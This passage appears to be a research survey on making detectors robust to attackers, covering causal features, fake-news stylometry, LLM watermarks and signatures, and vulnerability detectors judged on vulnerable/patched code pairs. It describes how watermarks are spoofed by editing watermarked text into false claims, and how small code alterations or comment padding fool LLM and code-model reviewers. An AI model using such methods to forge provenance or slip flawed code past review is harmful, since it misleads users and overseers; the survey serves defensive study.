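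Dropping every non-causal feature can also hurt performance. In Horowitz and Rosenfeld's experiments, a method that retrained on causal features alone improved much less over ten rounds than their method, which used all the features. Accuracy fell slowly when they treated randomly chosen features as the wrong type, but sharply when they discarded the same features. They simulated customers whose labels could improve, so the numbers don't carry over to attackers, but the results suggest that a defender should be reluctant to discard correlational features merely because they aren't causes.

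### Finding the causes and measuring them

A developer still has to find the causal features, and a detector's training data don't identify them. Schölkopf and colleagues describe an earlier difficulty: most inputs arrive as pixels or bytes, with no list of causal variables. Learning those variables from such data is an open problem.

A detector may measure even a correctly identified cause only through a proxy. A bank infers income from a payslip, which an applicant can forge. A scanner infers that a program will encrypt files from byte patterns typical of encryption code. In a causal graph, the payslip and the byte pattern are effects of the cause, so changing either one doesn't change the label. The numerical codes that hid JavaScript from PDFRate worked because of this gap between a feature and its measurement. This is the most serious objection to the causal account, because none of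 its guarantees hold if an attacker can change the recorded value of a cause without changing the cause.

Interventions can solve the first problem, and people's attempts to influence a classifier sometimes act as interventions. Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues (2021), in *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics*, imagine a university whose records show that both school grades and the make of the parents' car predict success. If admissions staff reward grades, students study more and do better at university, so grades still predict success. But families can respond to a reward for expensive cars by renting one for the visit day, which makes cars a weaker predictor. A university that keeps retraining its admissions formula will come to rely on grades.

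Bechavod and colleagues prove a version of this for a linear model. People change whichever feature gives them the best return, the learner periodically refits its weights to all the data so far, and after enough rounds the weights come close to the true effects. The proof assumes that changing one feature affects only that feature and the label, and it relies on a particular rule for choosing between sets of weights that fit the data equally well. If people always change two features together in the same proportion, no amount of data can show which of the two matters.

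The result covers only genuine changes, not cheating. Bechavod and colleagues state that cheating would not help reveal the causal features, because it never changes the true label. A student who cheats on an exam gets a better score but learns nothing. In data full of such cheating, exam scores would lose their link with success, just as rented cars do, and the university might stop using a measure of something that matters. Most of what a security team sees from attackers is cheating. Retraining on it can reveal which measurements attackers have learned to fake, but not which underlying properties cause the harm.

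Defenders have an advantage over universities because they can intervene themselves, as Tong and colleagues did when they deleted objects from malicious PDFs. Researchers have since applied the same idea to AI agents by changing parts of the input and rerunning the agent. Such experiments solve the proxy problem only if the deployed detector measures what the experiment changed.

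## 2019 onward: writing style and watermarks that outlast a change of meaning

Whether a news article is true depends on facts outside the text. In 2019, as language models (programs that write by repeatedly predicting the next word) began to produce plausible news, some researchers hoped to detect fake articles without checking those facts. If machines wrote the fake articles and people wrote the real ones, a classifier would only have to recognise machine writing.

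### Style as a cue for falsehood

*Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) introduced Grover, a language model that writes an article to fit a given headline, date, author and news site. When Grover rewrote articles from propaganda sites, readers' average rating of their trustworthiness rose from 2.19 to 2.42 out of 3. Zellers and colleagues then trained several classifiers on 5,000 Grover articles and 5,000 human ones. The best existing model classified 73% of new articles correctly, while a version of Grover adapted for the task reached 92%. Grover's imperfect predictions make a long article drift away from the way people write, and the usual methods of limiting that drift leave their own traces.

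The labels in this test were "human" and "machine", so a person's lie counts as human and an accurate report that a journalist drafted with a language model counts as machine. Machine style therefore only correlates with falsehood, and it stops being useful once honest writers use the same tools.

Earlier research had found that people write differently when they lie. In *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News* (2019), Schuster, Shah and colleagues argued that a language model keeps the same style whether its output is true or false, so style can show who or what wrote a text but not whether it is true. They built two test sets to check this.

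The first adds a short statement to a real article. The researchers took CNN stories with questions about them, had Grover answer each question in a sentence, and labelled the answers by hand. They discarded the 29% that made no sense and sorted the rest into true and false classes. They also removed the sentence containing the answer from each story. Because Grover wrote both classes, this is close to a distribution-matched test.

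The second makes small edits to New York Times articles. A program deletes some occurrences of "not" or "no" and inserts the same number elsewhere, so counting negations doesn't show whether an article was edited. The program uses a language model to find places where the new word sounds natural.

The detector was the largest Grover classifier, which the researchers retrained on examples of each task.

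| Text under test | Classes to separate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| News article with one added sentence | human or machine | 95% |
| Answers to questions about a story | human or machine | 83% |
| Answers to questions about a story | true or false, all by machine | 71% |
| Article with 2 negations changed | original or altered | 53% |
| Article with 10 negations changed | original or altered | 65% |

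The two rows on answers give the clearest comparison, because only the "real" class differs. The detector scored 83% when people wrote the real answers and it could use style, but 71% when Grover wrote both the real and the false answers. Even 71% probably overstates how well it could tell true from false. A single false claim made an answer false, so false answers tended to be longer, and a simple classifier using only length reached 56%. On answers of up to ten words, the detector's accuracy fell to 62%.

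Some of the errors on altered articles may come from the labels, because some articles in the "fake" class may have contained little that was false. A person who looked for the altered articles, with the negations highlighted, recognised 59% of them. The researchers examined the ones this reader had missed and found that the added negation had changed the meaning in only 60% of those.

One volunteer judged the answers from the text alone and got an F1 score of 0.68, slightly below the detector's 0.71. A second volunteer, who could consult outside sources, got 0.84. The size of the gap between the volunteers is uncertain, with one person in each condition and about 100 examples, but the obvious reason for it is that the second could check whether the claims were true.

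The detector depended on examples from the attacker even to recognise machine writing. Without them, it still scored 90% on complete articles by another model, but only 37% on human articles with one machine-written sentence.

### How a watermark scores a text

The traces that Grover relied on were accidental, and a better language model might leave fewer of them. A watermark is a trace that the model's owner adds on purpose. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed a design that many later ones follow. In its common form, it works like this:

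1. Before the model picks each token (a word or part of a word), a secret key and the previous token determine a random-looking split of the vocabulary into a green list and a red list.
2. The model slightly raises the probability of every green token, then picks as usual.
3. A detector that has the key rebuilds the lists and counts the green tokens in a text.

If a share γ of the vocabulary is green, ordinary text of T tokens should contain about γT green ones. With G green tokens in the text, the detector computes

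z = (G − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T),

which is the excess of green tokens measured in standard deviations. A common threshold is 4. As *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) explains, the usual way to turn z into a false-alarm rate is to assume that scores of unmarked text follow a normal curve, in which case about one such text in 32,000 would exceed 4 by chance. *Flip, Don't Shuffle* (2026) found that real scores do not follow the curve exactly, because the choice of words in ordinary text is not independent of the lists. The figure is therefore only approximate.

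A hypothetical watermarked text has 200 tokens, 142 of them green, with half the vocabulary green. Without a watermark, we would expect 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 7.07, so z is 42/7.07, or 5.94. If an attacker inserts "not" into a sentence, the edit affects at most two places in the count, the new word and the word after it, whose green list depends on the word before. The table uses the worst case for the watermark, in which every affected token ends up red and every affected token of the original had been green.

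| Edit | Green tokens | z |
|---|---|---|
| None | 142 of 200 | 5.94 |
| Insert "not" | 141 of 201 | 5.71 |
| Replace 3 separate words | 136 of 200 | 5.09 |
| Replace 6 separate words | 130 of 200 | 4.24 |

An attacker without the key will usually do less damage than this. Half of the affected tokens will be green by chance, compared with 71% before, so each replacement removes about 0.42 green tokens on average. One replacement is enough to make a sentence false, but bringing the score down to 4 would take about 33 scattered replacements.

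An edit damages the watermark more when each green list depends on more of the preceding tokens, because changing one word disturbs every list computed from it. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) notes that short windows are more robust for this reason. One scheme, Unigram, uses the same green list throughout, so replacing a word affects only that word's contribution to the watermark.

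### Keeping the mark and changing the facts

Designers wanted watermarks to survive rewriting because they expected users to reword text to hide its origin, as a student might with an essay. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) reports that a watermark survived even strong rewriting by people. The detector needed 800 tokens on average to find it at a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000.

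*No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking* (Pang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows how an attacker can exploit a watermark's ability to survive editing to discredit the model's owner. In "piggyback spoofing", the attacker asks the model a harmless question, edits the watermarked answer until it is false or offensive, and presents it as the model's own work. This takes one query and no knowledge of the key. Earlier forgers first had to work out the watermark's pattern, which could take a million queries.

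Their example is a short biography of Alan Turing with a z-score of 5.98. The edited version has the same score, even though it gives the wrong years of birth and death, calls him American and credits him with work in musicology.

To test the attack at scale, they had GPT-4 change fewer than three words in watermarked text to make it inaccurate or reverse its meaning. Of the edited texts, 94.17% stayed above the threshold of 4. The researchers also read a random sample of 100 and judged 92 to be fluent and either inaccurate or opposite in meaning to the original. They reported an overall success rate of more than 90%, counting an attack as successful if the edited text was watermarked, fluent and inaccurate.

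They also measured how many offensive words an attacker could insert before a text failed the watermark test. Across three watermarks, the median text still passed after insertions amounting to more than 20% of its length, or about 40 words in a text of 200 tokens. They inserted the words at random positions, which would look odd to a reader, but a moderation model confidently flagged the results as violating its rules.

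The weakness follows from the definition of robustness. A watermark is (ε, δ)-robust if, for every text within ε edits of a watermarked one, the detector fails to find the watermark with probability below δ. This guarantee holds whatever the edits do to the meaning, so it also covers a false version of an answer that lies within ε edits, just as certified image classifiers had to keep their answer when a small change turned one digit into another. Pang and colleagues concluded that such attacks are inevitable for any robust watermark, and that a robust watermark alone cannot prove that content is authentic.

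The detector is largely right about the edited biography, because the model wrote nearly all of it. But its score averages over 200 tokens, so it can't show whether the model also wrote the false dates.

### Signing the words

A digital signature is designed to become invalid if the message changes. The owner signs a short digest of the message with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. *Bileve* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2024) hides such a signature inside the text a model generates. The model writes 44 tokens, signs them, and then chooses each of the next 256 tokens so that a hash function maps it to the next bit of the signature.

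A signature alone is too fragile to trace edited text. When the researchers changed 10% of the tokens at random, it identified none of the texts. Bileve therefore adds a statistical signal that survives editing, and still traced at least 99.8% of them. If the signature is valid, the text counts as unaltered. If the signature fails but the statistical signal is present, the text came from the model and somebody has changed it.

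This adds the verdict that a robust watermark lacks, but forcing tokens to carry exact bits makes the text less natural. Its perplexity, which measures how poorly another language model predicts the text, was higher than with an ordinary watermark. But Zhou and colleagues report that human readers noticed no loss of quality and that GPT-4 Turbo gave both kinds of text the same average score.

Bileve did much worse in a later test. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks*, ran its official code to compare it with their own method, and the signature failed on 91.1% of unaltered texts. Bileve signs the model's tokens, but the recipient gets plain text, and splitting that text into tokens again may produce different ones. When they checked the stored tokens instead, every signature was valid. Bileve's perplexity was 62.2,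 compared with 10.3 for their own method, and checking one text took 144 seconds.

The signature also protects the later words only weakly. Each later word carries one bit, so about half of all possible replacements carry the right bit. Because the hash function is public, an attacker can try different words until one matches. Zhou and colleagues consider this difficult because the word must also suit its context, and they add a test that looks for a section where the statistical signal is unusually weak. In their case study, the test found the one altered section out of five, but replacing a single word would weaken the signal far less.

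### Tying the mark to the meaning

Any change to a text, even a harmless one, invalidates its signature. *Defending LLM Watermarking Against Spoofing Attacks with Contrastive Representation Learning* (An, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a watermark intended to survive a paraphrase but disappear when the meaning changes. It replaces the random green list with one that a neural network f computes from the whole text. The detector recomputes the list from the text it receives. If the meaning is the same, the two lists should be similar and the excess of green tokens should remain.

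They trained f on sets of three texts: an original x, a paraphrase x⁺, and a version x⁻ with its sentiment reversed or with hate speech inserted. Training minimises

max(0, sim(f(x), f(x⁻)) − sim(f(x), f(x⁺)) + α),

where sim measures how similar two outputs are. The loss reaches zero once the paraphrase is closer to the original than the distorted version is, by a margin of at least α.

The network has to process the whole text because the word that decides the meaning may come last. If each list depends only on earlier words, changing "good" to "bad" at the end of a sentence doesn't affect any other word's contribution. A variant that used only the preceding text did much worse when the attacker edited only the second half.

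In a second article, *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust and Secure LLM Watermarking* (2025), the same researchers trained the network further, rewarding it directly for the detector's scores on marked, paraphrased and attacked texts. The table gives the chance, in percent, that a text of each kind scores higher than an unmarked one, so 50 means the detector does no better than chance. The ranges cover two language models and two sets of texts.

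| Method | Unedited | Paraphrased | Sentiment reversed | Hate speech inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four earlier watermarks | 97–100 | 61–89 | 90–99 | 96–100 |
| An and colleagues, first method | 96–99 | 67–81 | 29–38 | 19–34 |
| An and colleagues, with further training | 95–98 | 95–100 | 25–37 | 1–5 |

Both methods do what the earlier watermarks could not, though they detect unedited text slightly less well. In the last two columns, an edit that only erased the mark should give a figure of about 50. A figure of 1 means that nearly every attacked text scored below ordinary text, so the detector must be responding to something besides a missing mark.

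An and colleagues applied the same attacks to texts that had never carried a watermark. A network trained without a safeguard still separated the attacked versions from the originals almost perfectly, so it had learned a new shortcut, recognising hate speech and reversed sentiment. Their safeguard penalises the network for giving attacked, unmarked texts a non-neutral score, which reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

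The training data also limit which changes of meaning the network is likely to notice. Both projects tested reversed sentiment and inserted hate speech, and moving Turing's birth to 1950 involves neither. An and colleagues acknowledge the narrow range of attacks and add that each new language model needs its own trained network. The method also requires more computing because it marks text by paraphrasing it, so the model has to write an unmarked answer to a question and then rewrite it.

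*DualGuard* (2025) objects to the goal of making the watermark disappear when the meaning changes. The owner can then deny having produced the harmful text, but the detector doesn't identify the text as malicious or show where it came from, because unmarked text looks like anything a person wrote.

### A robust mark with a fragile one

In August 2026, Feng and colleagues returned to the idea of two signals and avoided exact signature bits. Their method, Cocktail, uses two sets of green and red lists with different keys. The robust lists depend only on the previous token. The fragile ones depend on everything written so far, so changing one word scrambles the fragile lists for all the words after it. Each signal gets its own z-score:

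- If both scores are high, the text is intact.
- If only the robust score is high, somebody has altered the text.
- If the robust score is low, the detector finds no watermark.

Both signals shape the choice of every token through repeated small adjustments that leave each token's probability unchanged on average. Perplexity stayed within the range of existing watermarks. To avoid Bileve's false alarms, the researchers made the lists depend on a standardised form of the text, which ignores invisible characters and treats look-alike letters as the same. When they replaced 30% of eligible letters with look-alikes, only 1% of the texts counted as altered.

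At thresholds that wrongly flagged 1% of intact texts, Cocktail detected 89.5% to 100% of altered texts, while none of four existing watermarks detected more than 23.1%. A developer can give either signal more weight, but doing so weakens the other. In one setting, strengthening the robust signal raised the share of paraphrased texts that the detector could still trace from 82.0% to 92.4%, but lowered detection of reversed sentiment from 99.4% to 97.2%.

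These tests used heavier edits than Pang's GPT-4 attack, replacing 5% or 10% of the tokens or allowing changes to up to 30% of the words to reverse the sentiment. Changing a single word doesn't affect the fragile signal before it, so about half of the signal survives an edit in the middle of a text and nearly all survives one near the end. Feng and colleagues acknowledge the weakness to edits near the end and suggest scoring the last part of a text separately.

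Cocktail also can't distinguish an edit that inserts a lie from one that corrects a spelling mistake. Its 1% false-alarm rate applies to exact copies, but people who draft with a language model routinely edit the result. If most of them do, Cocktail will usually label honest text "altered", and the label will be of little help in finding the rare malicious edit. The warning would be more useful to a publisher that releases finished text and expects nobody to change it.

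A text judged intact can still be false. Language models make factual errors without any attacker, and someone who prompts a model to write a false story gets a text with both signals undamaged. Detecting the falsehood still requires access to sources outside the text, which Schuster's second volunteer had.

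## 2021 onward: code detectors tested on near-identical pairs

Leaving one comparison out of a program can let an attacker take over a computer, just as inserting one "not" can make a news article false. A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an attacker can exploit, such as copying data into memory without checking that it fits. Code is easier to study than news in one respect, because when developers fix a vulnerability, the project's history keeps both the faulty function and the repaired one.

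Learned vulnerability detectors usually take the source code of one function and return a verdict, or a probability that the function is vulnerable. VDSimilar, a detector from 2021, learned from pairs of vulnerable and patched functions, but Lu, Rostami Mazrae and Lagaisse (2026) observe in *PatchCon* that researchers still evaluate most detectors only with standard scores for single functions.

### What a function shares with its patched version

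Two functions picked at random differ in project, author, purpose, length and vocabulary, and a detector can use any of these differences as a shortcut. A function and its patched version share nearly all of these traits. In the Linux kernel pairs that Lu and colleagues used for testing, 45% of the patches changed only one or two lines. One patch added the condition "|| set->dead", which stops the function from working on an object the kernel has already discarded.

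A patch is an edit that changes the label, here from harmful to harmless. An attacker who deletes the check that a patch added makes the same edit in reverse. A detector that relies on the text the two versions share gives both the same answer, so it must get one wrong. The pair is therefore close to a distribution-matched test.

Two collections from 2024 helped establish pairs of vulnerable and patched code as a test for detectors. Risse and Böhme published VulnPatchPairs and found that detectors struggled to tell the two versions apart, as Bian, Li and colleagues (2026) recount in *Mitigating fix reversal*. Risse and Böhme also found that edits that don't change a program's behaviour could substantially reduce a detector's accuracy. For PrimeVul, Ding and colleagues removed duplicates more strictly and separated training from test data by date. They counted a pair as correct only if the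 model flagged the vulnerable version and cleared the patched one.

Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, list PrimeVul's original results. Seven-billion-parameter models trained for the task classified both versions correctly in 1.6% to 3.0% of pairs and labeled both not vulnerable in 84% to 88%. GPT-4, prompted to reason step by step, classified both correctly in 12.94%.

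### Four outcomes and the guessing baseline

A model gives two answers for each pair, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Patched version cleared | Patched version flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **Vulnerable version flagged** | correct | both flagged |
| **Vulnerable version cleared** | both cleared | reversed |

Suppose a model ignores the code and flags each function at random with probability q. It flags the vulnerable version with probability q and clears the patched one with probability 1 − q, so it gets the pair right with probability q(1 − q). The chance of a reversed pair is the same. It flags both with probability q² and clears both with probability (1 − q)². Since

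q(1 − q) = 1/4 − (q − 1/2)²,

the guesser never gets more than 25% of pairs right, and reaches 25% only by flagging half of all functions.

On paired data, a model that guesses at random can raise its F1, the usual score for single functions, by flagging more functions. F1 equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP counts the vulnerable functions that the model flags, FP counts the false alarms and FN counts the misses. PrimeVul's paired test set has 435 pairs, or 870 functions. A model that flags all of them has 435 true positives, 435 false alarms and no misses, so its F1 is 870/1,305, or 0.67, even though it gets no pair right. If a model flags each function at random with probability q, the expected counts on any set of pairs give an F1 of 2q/(1 + 2q), which rises with q.

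| Share of functions flagged at random | Pairs right | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 0.17 |
| 50% | 25% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 9% | 0.64 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.67 |

Among classifiers that only guess, the one that flags everything has the highest F1. Published results have the same problem. Cichoń and Dmitruk point to a table for another set of pairs, PairVul, in which labeling everything vulnerable gives the best F1. On a third set, JitVul, GPT-4o had an F1 of 0.66 but got about 1% of pairs right.

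A better measure is the share of correct pairs minus the share of reversed pairs, which Cichoń and Dmitruk call the net score. A guesser's net score averages zero, whatever q is. Ordinary accuracy also works if the test contains only complete pairs. A correct pair adds two right answers, a reversed pair adds none, and each of the other two outcomes adds one, so accuracy is 1/2 plus half the net score.

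### What F1 measured in 2026

In September 2026, Cichoń and Dmitruk tested how much this problem affects real models. They ran seven models through their providers' interfaces on six sets of pairs, and 61 smaller open models on one of those sets. Each model judged every function three times, and they took the majority verdict. The table shows results for five models on 1,000 pairs.

| Model | Correct | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed | Net score | F1 |
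|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| grok-4.3 | 25.4% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 3.7% | 21.7% | 0.667 |
| opus-4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% | 15.8% | 0.628 |
| qwen3-8b | 20.7% | 44.3% | 23.7% | 11.2% | 9.5% | 0.590 |
| gpt-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% | 9.2% | 0.672 |
| qwen3-coder | 10.2% | 41.1% | 45.3% | 3.4% | 6.8% | 0.524 |

Across the 42 combinations of model and test set, F1 mainly reflected how readily a model flagged code. Its rank correlation with the share of pairs in which both versions were flagged was 0.86. Its rank correlation with the share of correct pairs was only 0.16, with an uncertainty range that included zero. For example, gpt-5.2 and grok-4.3 had almost equal F1 scores, but grok-4.3 got more than twice as many pairs right.

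A coin flip gets 25% of pairs right and reverses another 25%, so a model that gets fewer than 25% right can still do better than a coin if it reverses few pairs. Opus-4.8 reversed only 1.9%. Still, the net score was statistically indistinguishable from zero for 37 of the 68 models. For 64 of the 68, the two versions received the same verdict more often than the model's overall flag rate would predict. These verdicts depended largely on the text that both versions share, which cannot determine the label.

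Other choices in the test made little difference. Using a second model to interpret the written analysis, instead of taking the verdict from a required line, changed the share of correct pairs by a median of 0.1 percentage points. But Cichoń and Dmitruk used only one prompt, and they showed each model one function at a time, so the scores don't apply to a system that can open other files or run the program. Newer models have also replaced several of those in the table.

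### When one function is not enough

Some pairs may be impossible to judge from the function alone. A function that copies data without checking its length is dangerous only if some caller also fails to check it first. Risse, Liu and Böhme (2025) found by manual inspection that many functions in this kind of data are vulnerable only because of how they are called. The callers help determine o(x), but φ(x) leaves them out, so the same function text can need different labels in different programs.

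This objection limits what we can conclude about a model from a low score, and nobody has measured how well people do on the pairs in the September comparison. Labels are also a problem, because most datasets treat a function as vulnerable if a security patch changed it. A patch can tidy up one function while repairing another, and then neither version of the tidied function is vulnerable. Cichoń and Dmitruk cite an earlier audit that found that 20% to 71% of the labels in such datasets were inaccurate.

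Missing context probably doesn't explain all the failures. Cichoń and Dmitruk report that Wang and Huang (2026) got 64% of PrimeVul's 435 pairs right using several cooperating agents that first wrote down what the code was supposed to do. The other results Cichoń and Dmitruk collected for models without special training reached about 22% at most. The pairs were already public, so the agents' underlying model may have seen some of the patches. If it hadn't, the 64% result means that most of the pairs contain enough information for a correct answer.

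Cichoń and Dmitruk also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. They used it to score the two versions of each pair and counted how often the vulnerable version scored higher, which would happen half the time by chance. On pairs of nearly equal length, the median over 67 models was 78%. For the six models they examined in detail, rankings based on the models' written verdicts were correct only 50% to 57% of the time.

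However, ranking two versions is easier than judging one, and the probe's accuracy fell to 55% when the patch removed code instead of adding it. It had apparently learned to recognise the kind of code patches add. That is useful, but it is another correlated feature, because a programmer can add a check that doesn't fix the mistake.

### Length as a remaining cue

Most patches add code, and in the September comparison the patched version was longer in 87.5% of pairs. Someone who saw both versions and always called the shorter one vulnerable would have done far better than any of the models. A detector that processes one function at a time can't use that rule, but length can still mislead it.

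Across whole datasets, by contrast, longer functions are more likely to be vulnerable. Bian and colleagues divided PrimeVul's training functions by length into five groups of about equal size. Only 0.27% of the shortest functions were vulnerable, compared with 9.38% of the longest. A detector that learns to associate length with danger will tend to give the patched version of a function a higher probability of being vulnerable, because the patch made it longer. Bian and colleagues call this error fix reversal.

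PairRank is the percentage of pairs in which a model gives the vulnerable version of a function a higher probability of being vulnerable than the patched version, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 50%. Four widely used code models trained on PrimeVul all scored lower, between 41.9% and 45.6%. On pairs where the patch lengthened the function by more than 15%, one of them, CodeBERT, scored 25.8%.

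Ordinary tests did not reveal this failure. Ranking PrimeVul's test functions by length alone placed a randomly chosen vulnerable function above a randomly chosen harmless one 81.3% of the time. Ranking them by CodeBERT's scores did so 83.6% of the time.

One pair comes from the code that the operating system SerenityOS uses to open ZIP archives. The vulnerable version doesn't check the lengths of two fields, so it may read past the end of the data. CodeBERT didn't flag this version, but it did flag the patched version, which adds the missing checks. It also flagged the vulnerable version after the researchers inserted meaningless comments as long as those checks. The comments had the same effect as the repair because both made the function longer.

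The researchers repeated the experiment on 133 pairs, padding functions with ordinary comments taken from other code. Comments don't affect what a program does, so the correct labels stay the same. The table gives PairRank in percent.

| Comparison | CodeBERT | UniXcoder | GraphCodeBERT | CodeT5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair | 12 | 28 | 22 | 19 |
| Both versions padded by the same amount | 20 | 33 | 30 | 23 |
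| Vulnerable version padded to equal length | 83 | 49 | 56 | 77 |
| Vulnerable version padded until it is the longer one | 91 | 59 | 70 | 89 |

Padding only the vulnerable version reversed most of CodeBERT's rankings, while padding both versions changed little. Length was evidently a strong cue, but not the only influence. When the comments contained only hyphens, CodeBERT reached only 28% at equal length and GraphCodeBERT hardly changed. The 133 pairs also came from a selected group in which the patch had lengthened the function, and fix reversal was worse in that group than in the full test set.

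### Training on what a patch changes

Some researchers have tried to make detectors ignore cues like length by drawing on causal reasoning. CausalVul, by Rahman, Ceka and colleagues (2024), deals with features such as variable names, which may go along with vulnerabilities but don't cause them. As Bian and colleagues describe it, the method averages over such features. In simplified form, if b is the set of names in a function, the detector replaces its estimate for those particular names with

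Σ P(vulnerable | code, b) P(b),

where the sum covers many possible sets of names, each weighted by how common it is. Renaming a variable should then matter less. The averaging can only neutralise features that the developer has thought to include.

CFVul, a method Bian and colleagues published in late 2026, applies the same idea to length. CodeBERT normally processes only the first 510 tokens of a function, so it misses any repair that comes later. CFVul divides the whole function into short overlapping windows and combines them into a summary z. A final classifier f receives z and the function's length L as separate inputs.

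During training, CFVul gives both versions of a pair the same length L̄, halfway between their real lengths on a logarithmic scale. If d = f(z_vulnerable, L̄) − f(z_patched, L̄), it adds a penalty of

log(1 + e^(−d)).

The penalty is 0.69 when the two versions score the same, 0.13 when the vulnerable version scores 2 higher, and 2.13 when it scores 2 lower. In use, the detector receives only one function. It computes the probability at 32 fixed lengths and averages the results, so the function's own length no longer affects the result through L.

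CFVul raised CodeBERT's PairRank on PrimeVul from 41.9% to 59.4%. For patches that lengthened the function by more than 15%, PairRank rose from 25.8% to 48.4%. PairRank also improved on three other datasets and with four other models. Without the pair penalty, it was only 39.0%. F1 on ordinary test functions fell from 0.225 to 0.193, as one would expect when a detector stops using a cue that works on ordinary data.

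Length can still affect CFVul's estimate through z. Adding ordinary comments to a vulnerable function raised the estimate in about three quarters of the 133 selected pairs, although with CodeBERT this happened in nearly all of them. Each result also comes from a single training run.

Lu and colleagues' PatchCon, which appeared at about the same time, uses contrastive learning, which trains a network to represent functions with the same label similarly and functions with different labels differently. A vulnerable function and its patch are the hardest pair to separate, so PatchCon gives them twice the weight of other pairs with different labels. Removing these pairs from training reduced the share of test pairs the detector got right from 32.6% to 7.2%.

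The table compares PatchCon with two earlier contrastive methods on Linux kernel code. The later vulnerabilities date from May 2025, more than a year after the newest one in the training data. The net scores are calculated from the published shares of correct and reversed pairs.

| Method | Main test: correct | Main test: reversed | Main test: net | Later vulnerabilities: correct | Later vulnerabilities: reversed | Later vulnerabilities: net |
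|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCon | 32.6% | 12.0% | 20.6% | 16.2% | 10.8% | 5.4% |
| DELTA | 20.6% | 6.0% | 14.6% | 12.6% | 1.8% | 10.8% |
| SCL-CVD | 15.0% | 4.2% | 10.9% | 13.5% | 2.7% | 10.8% |

PatchCon is clearly ahead on the main test, but different functions from the same vulnerability can appear in both the training and test data. On pairs without that overlap, its share of correct pairs fell to 24.0%. On the 111 pairs from later vulnerabilities, PatchCon still got the most right, but it reversed so many others that its net score was half that of the other two methods. It got 18 right and reversed 12, while DELTA got 14 right and reversed 2. With so few pairs, the ranking could easily change with more data, but the result gives a reason to doubt that PatchCon learned a general way to recognise repairs.

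Results for individual patches are mixed too. PatchCon's estimate fell from 0.74 to 0.26 when a patch added the "set->dead" condition. When another patch added a missing check for failed memory allocation, the estimate barely changed, from 0.9981 to 0.9988.

The largest reported gain comes from pairs that a language model wrote. In *VISION* (2025), Egea, Halder and Dutta took PrimeVul functions related to input checking and had GPT-4o-mini make a small change to each that reversed its label. For example, replacing a fixed string with unchecked user input makes a safe function vulnerable. They trained a graph neural network, which represents a function as a network of connected statements, on different mixes of original and rewritten code. When trained only on originals, it got 4.5% of pairs right and labelled both versions safe in most of the rest. It got 95.8% right when trained on equal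 amounts of original and rewritten code.

That result is hard to interpret because the vulnerable and harmless functions mostly come from different sources. In the full collection, GPT-4o-mini wrote 13,349 of the 13,778 vulnerable functions, while 13,349 of the 13,778 harmless functions are originals. A classifier that only recognised GPT-4o-mini's edits would get about 97% of pairs right and swap the labels in the rest. One rewritten function printed in the article also contains a comment that identifies the vulnerability, although the conversion to a graph may discard comments.

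Egea and colleagues repeated the rarer kinds of example during training, which should weaken this shortcut, but using it still raises a network's score on the test. The network trained on equal amounts reversed 3.8% of pairs, close to the rate the shortcut would produce. Another mixture, with 60% originals, reversed none and got 93.7% right, which the shortcut alone wouldn't produce. A more informative test would have GPT-4o-mini rewrite every function and change the label of only half of them.

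A patch is an intervention on the program, so pairs of code from before and after a patch contain causal evidence that a collection of unrelated functions lacks. But a patch often changes several things at once, such as the missing check, the code's length and its error messages. If these always change together, no number of pairs can show which change removed the vulnerability. Fake repairs, which resemble a patch but leave the mistake in place, would separate the effects of these changes, and an attacker submitting code to a project has an obvious reason to try them. Bian and colleagues say they have not tested CFVul on fake repairs but plan to.

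### Familiar code that models misread

A language model can also misjudge code because it closely resembles common code. *Trust Me, I Know This Function* (Bernstein, Beste and colleagues, 2025) studied small alterations to functions that appear often in textbooks and public code. In one example, a function checks whether a character is a vowel by looking it up in the list "aeioAEIOU". The lowercase u is missing, so the function returns false for "u". Models still answered that "u" counts as a vowel, as it would in the usual version.

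If P is the familiar function and P′ the altered one, the definition requires

exec(P′) ≠ exec(P) and f(P′) ≈ f(P),

where exec is what happens when the code runs and f is the model's interpretation of it. The behaviour changes and the interpretation doesn't. Jacobsen and colleagues' definition of excessive invariance has the same form, with execution in place of the human judge.

The researchers placed altered functions in larger programs so that each whole program behaved as it had before. The edit changes the function's behaviour but not the model's prediction for it. The whole program's behaviour stays the same, but the model's prediction for it becomes wrong. Whether the edit counts as label-changing or label-preserving therefore depends on whether the reviewer has to judge the function or the whole program.

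To measure the effect, Bernstein and colleagues asked three models to predict the output of 50 Python programs and compared the answers with the real output. They excluded programs that the models often got wrong before any code was inserted. As a control, they inserted the familiar function without the alteration, to rule out the added code alone as the cause of a failure.

| Model | Original program | With the familiar function | With the altered function |
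|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 93.5% | 8.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.3% | 77.2% | 17.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.2% | 88.2% | 24.1% |

The control lowered accuracy by at most about seven percentage points, while the alteration always lowered it by at least 60. The models could interpret the added code but failed to detect the small change in it. Accuracy was also low, averaging 19% to 25%, after the researchers translated the altered functions into C, Rust and Go. Replacing every name with a random string made little difference, so the cue must lie mostly in the structure of the code. Adding a detailed warning with an example left average accuracy at 16.7%.

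The researchers kept only alterations that GPT-4o had already misread, and fewer than one in ten of their attempts produced one. These figures therefore do not estimate how often a model misses an ordinary mistake. Newer models have since replaced all three models in the table.

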